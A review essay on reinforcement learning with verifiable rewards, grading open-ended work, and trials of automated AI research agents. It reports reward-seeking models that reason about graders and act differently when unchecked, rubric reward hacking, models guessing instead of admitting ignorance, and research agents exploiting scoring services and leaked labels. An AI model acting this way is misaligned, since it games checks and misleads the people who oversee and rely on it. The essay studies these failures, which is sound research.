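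Style may therefore inflate the gains from chat training, since the reward model and the judge can favor the same style. If so, the 45% and 71% calculated for Qwen3-4B-Base would understate how much useful skill transfers from mathematics. Yin and colleagues partly addressed this by adjusting the Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting, and the chat-trained model still led, 77.0 to 62.8. The base model's trouble finishing its answers has the opposite effect, making transfer look larger than it is, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

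Human ratings could help, but few of these experiments used them. Yin and colleagues used none. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind ranking of responses to 50 WildBench prompts. The chat-trained model that reasoned before responding beat the one that didn't 62% of the time, but with so few prompts, chance could produce a margin of that size. The ranking also didn't include a model trained only on mathematics, so it doesn't test the finding about transfer.

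A more useful test would use open-ended questions whose answers became clear later. For example, researchers could collect pairs of proposed experiments that experts had found hard to choose between, wait until both had been run, and then ask models which was more informative. Comparing a model's accuracy before and after training on code would estimate τ for research judgment. The experiments would have to be new, so that the models could not have read about them.

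### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Training with verifiers can also change how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.1 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer scored −0.5 instead, guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. *Absolute Zero* does give −0.5 for a wrong answer, but it scores "I don't know" no higher, so guessing is still the better strategy.

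*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 63. But on the questions both models attempted, their accuracy was almost identical, at 17.4% and 17.1%.

Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause. A third model of the same size, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, left 76 questions unanswered. The effect on reliability also varied. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-V3 left 480, but R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%), and its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

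The problem is clearer with questions that have no correct answer, because any confident answer to them is wrong. Tu and colleagues cite Song and others (2025) as evidence that models often refuse far less after RLVR. Self-generated curricula could make this worse, because their validity filters are designed to remove questions that are ambiguous or have no definite answer. The solver then practises only on questions it is supposed to answer. In research, however, the correct answer is often that the evidence doesn't settle the question. Designers could include some unanswerable questions and reward the solver for recognising them, if they could reliably identify such questions themselves.

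Chat training can also make a model worse at following simple instructions. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason and respond to chat requests, and its score on IFEval, which tests instructions such as "do not use commas", fell from 75.6 to 57.1. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble telling whether a response has followed such instructions. A verifier could check this easily, which is another reason to combine verifiable rewards with a reward model.

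### Reward-seeking as a trait that transfers

Unwanted habits can also transfer between tasks. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games with built-in loopholes, which models often learned to exploit without being told to. A model might learn a trick for one game, or it might learn a more general habit, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking matters more for open-ended work than a trick for one game does, because it could affect tasks the model never trained on.

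*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a version of an OpenAI model that was asked to produce a random odd number. Its input also contained a stray note indicating that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such reasoning isn't always visible, so the researchers measured reward-seeking by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that graders reward one style of Python code and the company's leadership prefers another. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. If the first copy used its graders' preferred style 80% of the time and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the "grader gap" would be 50 percentage points. The documents need the opposing preference because, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive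 Belief Updates* (2026) explains, a model that learned only what graders prefer might adopt that style because it assumed users wanted it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap generally grew from early to late stages. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, stayed small, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

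The habit also showed up in tests of honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed that graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behaviour changed much less. Such a model could do well on a test of research integrity because it expected a grader to reward integrity, and then behave differently when it thought nobody was checking.

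To check that the measure worked, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit faulty rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. However, the o3 results don't isolate the effect of verifiers, because they come from one training run and a model could learn in the same way to produce whatever a reward model scores highly.

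*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model of training, hypothesizes that broadening a curriculum might make reward-seeking more likely. Reward-seeking, or working out what the grader will score highly, can earn rewards in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns them only there. As the variety of environments grows, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if the model being trained rarely did it at first. In the mathematical model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety it needs to become dominant.

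The experiments with mixed training suggest that designers should add open-ended tasks to a verifiable curriculum. But if the hypothesis is right, each new kind of task with an imperfect grader would also increase the model's incentive to learn about its graders. To test this, researchers could train copies of one model on equal numbers of tasks, where some copies get tasks from one domain and others from many, and measure whether the grader gap grows faster with the broader mix.

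## Attempts to make open-ended work checkable

Adding open-ended tasks to a curriculum requires a way to grade them. Yin and colleagues got large gains on chat benchmarks with a reward model trained on preferences, but a model in training can learn to exploit this kind of reward model. Other researchers have tried to attach something checkable to open-ended work, such as a question with a known answer or a list of narrow requirements. If this worked for most tasks, a validity filter would be unlikely to favour code and arithmetic.

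### Choosing between two answers

*Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turned open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions. Each question shows a request and two responses, one of which an existing dataset marks as preferred. The model reasons about which is better and answers A or B. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the preferred response and 0 otherwise.

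When the researchers trained a model on these questions alone, its responses became very short, probably because the task required only a letter as the answer. They therefore added a second training task, in which the model wrote full responses to a small set of ordinary prompts and a reward model scored them. This score had a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for the multiple-choice reward.

A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model trained this way averaged 40.8 on seven benchmarks, up from 32.7. Reinforcement learning with the reward model alone reached 37.5, which is 3.29 points lower. Nearly half of that gap came from AlpacaEval. When both methods used the same prompts, the advantage was 1.75 points, and for a model without prior training in reasoning it was only 0.5. The extra preference data alone doesn't explain the gain, since training the model directly to favour the preferred responses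 reached only 33.8.

The method can handle the earlier question of which of two research plans is better if someone labels the better one, but nothing checks that label. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the model would learn the labellers' mistakes along with their insights. The multiple-choice reward also doesn't measure the quality of the model's own writing, so that can improve only through the reward model or through transfer between judging and writing.

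### Matching a reference answer

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, compared responses with reference answers written by another model. A language model first lists the key points of each reference answer and picks out keywords for each point. During training, a program finds those keywords in the solver's response. The content reward for a key point is

longest sequence of keywords in the same order in both texts / number of keywords in whichever text has more

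Suppose the reference answer mentions rent, wages and tax, in that order. A response that mentions wages, rent and tax shares a sequence of two with the reference and earns 2/3. A response that gives the correct list twice earns 3/6, so repetition lowers the reward. The total reward averages the content reward over all key points, then averages that with a style reward from short Python programs that check features such as length and formatting.

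Jiang and colleagues used a reward based on keywords and their order to raise a 3-billion-parameter base model's average score on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 31.1. The same base model averaged 28.8 when trained with a reward model, and 30.5 when trained to imitate ten times as many reference answers. The order of the keywords was essential. When the reward measured only the share of keywords present, the model wrote long responses to include as many as possible, and its average fell to 17.8.

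They also trained the model on mathematics alone, which raised its open-ended average to 22.6. This improvement was about 60% of the gain from open-ended training, similar to the transfer in other Qwen base models. Training on an equal mix of mathematics and open-ended tasks reached 30.7 on the open-ended benchmarks and matched mathematics-only training on the mathematical benchmarks, at 51.9.

The content reward doesn't measure whether a response is true. "Higher rent raises wages" and "higher rent never raises wages" contain the same keywords in the same order. The reward also penalises a response that makes a better argument than the reference answer but uses different terms. A self-generated curriculum would need a model at least as good as the solver to write reference answers for each new task. Jiang and colleagues used three reference answers per task.

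### Ticking off a checklist

*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) splits each request into yes-or-no criteria. One model writes the criteria before training, and another judges whether a response meets each one. The reward is the share of criteria met. If a request asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", a response that fails only the last criterion earns 2/3.

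Averaging several judgments cancels out some of the judge's errors. Dash and colleagues proved that if the errors are independent, the variance they add to the reward is at most 1/(4K) for K criteria. The disadvantage is that incomplete responses earn partial credit. For a response that fails at least one criterion, the checklist gives a more accurate training signal than a single overall verdict whenever

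(1 − q′ + α′Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q

Here Δ is the share of criteria the response meets, q is the probability that the judge rejects a faulty response, and q′ is the probability that it rejects an unmet criterion. The remaining term, α′, is q′ plus the probability that the judge accepts a met criterion, minus 1.

For the smaller of the two main judges, the measured values were 0.66 for q, 0.72 for q′ and 0.59 for α′. With five criteria, the condition holds for a response that meets two but not for one that meets three or four. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for near misses, although a checklist might still help with them.

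Dash and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 73.9 to 84.2 with the smaller judge and to 85.0 with the larger one. Training with exact rules instead of a judge raised it to 88.9. When each judge gave one overall verdict instead of using a checklist, the scores were 80.8 and 85.6, so the checklist helped the smaller judge but not the larger one.

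The source of the checklist also made a large difference. These are the IFEval scores after 200 training steps:

| Source of the checklist | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true constraints in the training data | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The first row is closest to a self-generated curriculum, where the proposer would have to write the criteria. With the smaller judge, the score rose only about one point above the starting score.

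Without outside help, the model in the loop would also have to judge its own responses. When the model being trained served as the judge, it learned to answer yes almost every time, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1 after 400 steps. Dash and colleagues stabilised the model by training it on labelled examples of met and unmet criteria and by penalising some of its yes answers on responses that had failed overall. Its score then reached 77.0 after 100 steps, but the labels had to come from outside the loop.

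For all of these results, Dash and colleagues chose instructions that a program could have checked, so that they could measure the judges' errors exactly. They acknowledge that more subjective tasks may not divide into separate pass-or-fail items.

### A research summary in five criteria

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to build on a paper and asks a model to summarise it. The paper reports that training on mathematics raised a model's chat scores. A checklist for the summary might be:

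1. It states the question that the paper set out to answer.
2. It names the model and the training data.
3. It gives the chat scores before and after training.
4. It mentions at least one limitation.
5. It is under 200 words.

A program could check the fifth criterion, and a competent judge could check the others. Suppose most of the gain came from the model learning to finish its answers. A summary that gives this as the limitation and one that mentions only that the researchers tested a single model would both score five out of five. But a researcher who read the second might spend months on an effect that disappears in any model that already finishes its answers.

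None of the criteria measures whether the summary identified the limitation that matters for the decision. A sixth criterion about unfinished answers would separate the two summaries, but whoever wrote it would already have made the judgment that the summary was supposed to provide. A more general criterion, such as "identifies the most important limitation", leaves that judgment to the grader. Breaking it into smaller questions might help, but someone would still have to weigh the answers.

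### Spotting the writer with missing information

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, created a known answer by hiding information. In their game, SpyRL, five players carry out the same task, such as summarising a government report. Four receive the full text, and the fifth, the spy, receives a copy with 20% hidden. The players then read all five summaries and vote on who the spy is.

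A player earns 1 for voting correctly and 0 otherwise. The program assigned the spy, so it can check each vote exactly. The writing reward depends on how many votes each summary attracts. If the spy receives m_s votes, another writer receives m, and the four writers with the full text average m̄ votes, the rewards are

spy: −β(m_s − m̄)

other writer: (β/4)(m_s − m̄) − λ(m − m̄)

The constants β and λ set the strength of each term. Suppose both are 1, the spy gets three votes, and one other writer gets two. The average m̄ is 0.5, so the spy receives −2.5, that writer receives −0.875, and the remaining three receive 1.125 each. The rewards add up to zero.

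Only the reward for voting has a verifier. The reward for writing is a score from learned judges, and the paper's pseudocode labels it "non-verifiable". The game steadily trains those judges on a question with a known answer, which seems to matter. In a version of the game for mathematics, the model's score on MATH500 rose from 68.2 to 79.5, but only to 72.3 when Wang and colleagues stopped training the judges.

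In blind rankings of stories, ten PhD students preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to its starting version in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on another. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated the trained model's stories about as good as those of a model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, with win rates of 48.9% and 48.2%. This comparison may favour the rival model, since GPT-4o also graded its training.

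The game favours qualities that hiding a passage can expose, such as completeness, because a summary that omits an important finding may look suspicious. But the game only withholds evidence. It doesn't create errors in how writers weigh that evidence, so if all five misjudge how far to trust the finding, the votes can't reveal the mistake.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether skills transferred between tasks. Training on summaries made models better at stories, and vice versa. The model trained on the mathematics game got worse at both, and on creative writing it won only 40.9% of comparisons with its starting version. Yin and colleagues found better results for mathematics training, although their solver learned from a verifier instead of votes.

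### Judges trained on checkable answers

Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own responses to open-ended tasks during training. According to the blog post *Kimi K2*, Moonshot first trained the judge on preference data. The judge then ranked responses by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics, some written by people. Throughout reinforcement learning, Moonshot updated the judge using the model's attempts at tasks that had verifiers. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025) describes the aim as grounding subjective judgments in objective performance.

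The approach assumes that a judge that gets better at recognising correct proofs or programs also gets better at recognising good essays. K2's benchmark scores can't confirm this, because the judge was only one of many parts of K2's training. A direct test would measure how often the judge agrees with experts' rankings of pairs of open-ended responses, before and after it trains on verifiable tasks.

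There is better evidence that judging skill carries over between verifiable domains. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) discusses JudgeRLVR, a judge trained only to tell whether mathematics answers are correct. It outperformed judges trained with domain-specific rewards on code, logic and general reasoning. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) trained a coach model to draw lessons from another model's first attempt at a mathematics problem and pass them on for a second attempt. Its advice also became more useful for text games and instruction following. These tasks all have answers or rules that a program can check.

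Solving verifiable problems doesn't seem to be enough to improve a model's ability to critique. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026), four versions of self-training raised a model's score on AIME, the mathematics competition, from 30.0 to between 35.3 and 41.3. Its score on CriticBench, a test of critiquing, barely changed, going from 62.8 to between 62.5 and 63.9. If judging skill transfers to open-ended work, it probably has to come from practice at judging.

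Not every later developer has followed Moonshot. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) kept verifiable and non-verifiable rewards separate and trained its judge on preference pairs.

### What happens when a model trains against a rubric

Rubrics make judges harder to fool on a fixed set of responses. In Yu and colleagues' test of misleading cases, a rubric raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 0.36 to 0.75, with the largest improvement on formatting, from 0.28 to 0.74. Even with a rubric, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.52 on formatting, which is close to guessing.

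Nobody had trained a model to exploit the rubrics in that test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied the effects of such training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. They used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, as a strong judge in others. A panel of three more capable models marked the same responses, but its marks did not affect training.

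They distinguished two ways the reward could go wrong. The judge might credit a response for a criterion it hadn't met, or the rubric might leave out something important.

To measure the judge's mistakes, they looked every 25 training steps at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit. They then calculated the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance.

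| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most of the new credit was undeserved. The weak judge's score kept rising, while the panel's levelled off. The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited things it only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

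A stronger judge reduced these errors but couldn't fix the rubric's flaws. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare responses from the medical model trained with that judge with those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

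The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% concerned errors or unwanted material. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones.

The panel members are language models too, and they could share blind spots. But such judges usually favour longer answers, which would have helped the trained model, so their preference for the original is fairly convincing. The missing-criteria explanation is less certain, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't rebalance the rubrics and retrain, and they ran each configuration only once.

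*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found a similar gap between judging and training. Ordinary judges were given rubrics written by a stronger reference judge, but models trained on their scores still did poorly when the reference judge evaluated them.

One possible remedy is to revise the criteria as the model changes. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several systems that do this. One trains the rubric writer alongside the solver, and another revises its rubrics using a record of earlier responses. This could catch a bad habit once it became visible, but someone or something would still have to recognise the habit as bad, which is difficult when the judge scores the flawed answer higher.

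*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to find a different criterion for each response. When the solver writes a biography, the critic names one claim that is probably false, and a checker looks it up in Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the claim is false, and the solver gets it otherwise. On eight-sentence biographies, 88.9% of facts were correct, compared with 86.7% for a method that checked every claim and needed more than five times as many checks. If a critic objected that the research summary had picked the wrong limitation, a checker could not settle the dispute by looking it up in an encyclopaedia.

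### Where the bias goes

These methods can reduce the pull toward code and arithmetic, but they replace it with a pull toward whatever can be expressed as a label, keyword, criterion or hidden passage. To see how this could happen in the two-family model, suppose half of the proposals are verifiable tasks, a quarter are open-ended tasks that suit a checklist, and a quarter are open-ended tasks that don't. The filter now accepts 90% of the first two groups and 30% of the third, and every accepted task still earns 0.5 on average.

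After ten rounds, open-ended tasks make up about 34% of proposals, compared with 5% when the filter treated them all as B tasks. But open-ended tasks that don't suit a checklist have fallen from 25% to under 2%. Someone who looked only at the total share of open-ended tasks would think the checklist had solved most of the problem.

A designer could set a quota for the third group, but its tasks would still need a grader that produced a useful signal. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, training against a learned judge cut the share of responses in the correct script from 98.6% to 24.5% on tasks that required English. A planned mix of 70% judge-scored and 30% verifier-scored prompts also failed. According to the report, when designers combine two sources of reward, the mix that matters is the one left after filtering.

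A wider range of checks also requires material from outside the loop. Zhang and colleagues needed preference labels, Jiang and colleagues needed reference answers, and Dash and colleagues needed a better checklist writer than the model in training. SpyRL needed no labels, but it drew its tasks from existing documents and writing prompts. Such material is plentiful for everyday writing, but when experts themselves get research judgments wrong, more of their labels would train the model to make the same mistakes.

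## Trials and records of automated research

A research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. Like the proposer in a self-generated curriculum, it sets many of its own tasks and needs some signal of which attempts worked. In two trials, researchers working with Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave agents alignment problems with scored results. The agents' weights did not change during the trials, so the results show how agents behave when they have a score to raise, but not how training on such work would affect them. AI companies have also begun to publish records of the work their own researchers hand to agents.

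### Nine agents and a performance gap

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. It stands in for a problem people may face later, supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. In the main task, the teacher predicted which of two chat responses people had preferred, and the student learned from those predictions, including the wrong ones.

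The agents tried to raise a number called performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy of a student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 70% has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

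Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example, the researchers' best student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' 79.4%.

The agents had more hours than the researchers and more freedom, because the researchers only tuned existing methods. But some of the agents' methods were simple enough that a person could easily have tried them. One method trained the student first on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller updates, and scored 0.68. None of the researchers' methods, which included training only on confident labels, scored above 0.23.

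Wen and colleagues chose this problem because it is outcome-gradable, meaning that anyone can judge success from a score. They acknowledge that most alignment research today is not outcome-gradable. Co-author Jan Leike has argued for starting with measurable problems. Judging chat responses is a fuzzy task, but it was verifiable here because public datasets already included labels from people who had compared the responses.

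Computing PGR requires correct labels, which the researchers in the trial had and hid from the agents. If people ever have to supervise systems that understand a problem better than they do, there may be no correct labels. Wen and colleagues expect that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents move on to problems without scores, but the trial did not include any such problem.

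### When every agent has the same idea

The researchers also measured how varied the agents' approaches were. Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families, such as filtering the data or combining several models, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the families in use at each moment. With nine agents, the entropy would be 3.17 bits if each worked in a different family, 0.99 bits if five worked in one family and four in another, and zero if all nine worked in the same family.

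When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few kinds of methods, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. A second team, whose agents each started from a different, loosely worded direction, kept trying varied methods, improved faster and finished with a higher PGR. The directions had to be loose, because when the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was again skewed toward self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work.

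The agents' crowding is more like the repetition in R-Zero's mathematics questions than like drift toward verifiable tasks, because the same score applied equally well to all eleven families. The remedy is similar to the one in *Search Self-play*, where a list from outside the loop kept the topics balanced. The comparison used one team of nine agents per condition, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

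Wen and colleagues ask whether automated research needs good taste in ideas or only enough different ones. Their results give some support for the second view, but only where ideas can be tested quickly. Each training run in the trial took less than two hours, so an agent could test a doubtful idea and drop it if it failed, while a researcher who can test only one idea a year has to judge it beforehand.

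### How well the methods carried over

The agents could submit answers to the scoring service as often as they liked, so they could have gradually fitted their methods to the test data. A better test is whether a method works on data that played no part in finding it. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to two other tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems were right and whether programs were right, allowing changes only to the settings. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the student's own untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

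The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods, which had scored 0.78 in the trial, at Anthropic's production scale with Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the student. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they hadn't drawn good enough initial guesses from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked with.

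The agents also exploited the scoring. They found patterns in the data that gave away answers, and they used the scoring service to learn more than it was supposed to reveal. None of the researchers had predicted these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Only very strict limits on submissions helped.

The agents found several ways to get the right labels in mathematics and code without using the weak teacher at all. Chat preferences were less vulnerable to this, so Wen and colleagues had the agents optimise on them and kept mathematics and code for testing. A program can easily check mathematics and code, which is normally a reason to train on them. But the experiment was about learning from an unreliable teacher, and an agent that can check answers for itself has no need to do that.

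### Ten alignment failures with benchmarks

A larger trial followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, hallucination and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each kind had three to five benchmarks for the agents to improve on.

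For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for the other agents to see.

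The score for each benchmark was similar to PGR. It measured how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score the method had closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours even improvement across benchmarks. Suppose one method closes 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on two others, while another closes 0.3 on all three. The uneven method has the higher ordinary average, 0.37 to 0.30, but the even method has the higher geometric mean, 0.30 to 0.21. A method that makes no improvement on at least one benchmark scores zero.

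Scores rose for all ten failures. To test whether the models' behaviour had really changed, the researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, which varied in how demanding they were. The hidden deception benchmark used a different dataset from the one the agents worked on, with different incentives to deceive, while the one for power seeking only used new games from the same collection.

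The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose one method per failure for two further tests. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented new scenarios, talked to the trained model for up to five turns and graded its worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. In the second, the same methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

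When the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the result did not generalise. A model can probably do well on one test by picking up its format or wording, but this is less likely to work across several tests from different sources, which have less in common apart from the behaviour they measure. The finding also fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete goals. A designer who wants agents to work on a new alignment failure therefore needs several independent ways to measure it, and many research problems lack these.

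Side effects appeared where measurement was imprecise. The researchers disqualified a method if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The instruction-following test had only 200 prompts, so this rule could miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The methods chosen for all ten failures lowered that score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be noise, but a drop in all ten cases suggests a real decline in instruction following. The agents had no reason to avoid this decline as long as their methods passed.

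### Comparing the agents with 28 researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop a method. Their ideas covered seven failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150.

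But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the chosen method works. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore take the result as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

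Another experiment tested whether human ideas helped as starting points. Thirty runs began from a researcher's idea, and thirty began from an idea the agents chose themselves. The two groups reached similar scores. All the agents had read the human literature first, so human ideas may still have helped both groups.

That literature also seems to have narrowed what the agents tried. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods followed one earlier paper's approach, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better responses over worse ones. Variety had no clear relation to the score, unlike in the weak-to-strong trial. This may be because these failures already have well-tested remedies, so the agents lost little by starting from the usual one.

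In two extra runs, the agents could submit only methods that a judge model considered novel. The winning methods received novelty ratings of 64 and 66, compared with 39 and 42 in the ordinary runs and 36 and 41 for the human ideas. In the conversation test, the novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents can therefore look beyond the standard methods when rewarded for it, though the results are uneven.

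A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The trial also produced a stronger result on a production model than the weak-to-strong trial. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Trained on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The agent had optimised for the same kind of automated audit that produced these scores, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

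### Why the trial left out work without a benchmark

Chen, Wen and Kirchner say they chose these ten failures because public benchmarks already measure them, the work takes up a lot of researchers' time, and automating it is comparatively safe. Their safety claim relies on an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an agent's errors can go unnoticed when human judgment is flawed. In the trial, they used a benchmark to judge whether a fix worked. They call such a benchmark objective, although language models graded some of the answers.

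They left out hard-to-supervise problems, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report, and scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate), and they accept that their results may not extend to such work. They also point to a gap within measurable work, because agents have no benchmark to optimise when a failure is new or was too mild in earlier models to attract attention.

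Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring them reliably could take many long runs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. This resembles the drift claim, but across a whole field, where researchers and agents choose the tasks instead of a proposer and favor faster results instead of higher rewards. The trial did not measure whether this happens.

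### What researchers hand to agents

Usage records cover problems that working researchers choose to delegate, rather than problems that a trial's designers choose. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

The agents' output grew in every category between January and August. In January, most of it was code for research and infrastructure. Technical help and experiment monitoring later grew markedly, while high-level planning remained "a minimal fraction" of the output. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

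The measure counts tokens, and planning needs few of them. An agent might write ten thousand lines of code to carry out a decision that took one sentence, so planning would account for a tiny share of the tokens even if agents made every decision. A better measure would count decisions and record who made them. The token count alone cannot show that people made most of the important decisions, but OpenAI's statement about its priorities suggests that they did.

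Over six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful delegated tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. For example, if a ten-week project is half crisp work and half fuzzy work, and agents do the crisp work four times as fast, the project takes 6.25 weeks and 80% of that time goes to the fuzzy work.

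Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights tasks by the time a person would need, so leading long engineering tasks would raise the share more than leading quick but important choices of direction. The share also relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

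University scientists delegate a different mix of work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI and two universities, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing, both largely fuzzy, made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists exploring possible directions often asked the model to propose what to investigate. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it.

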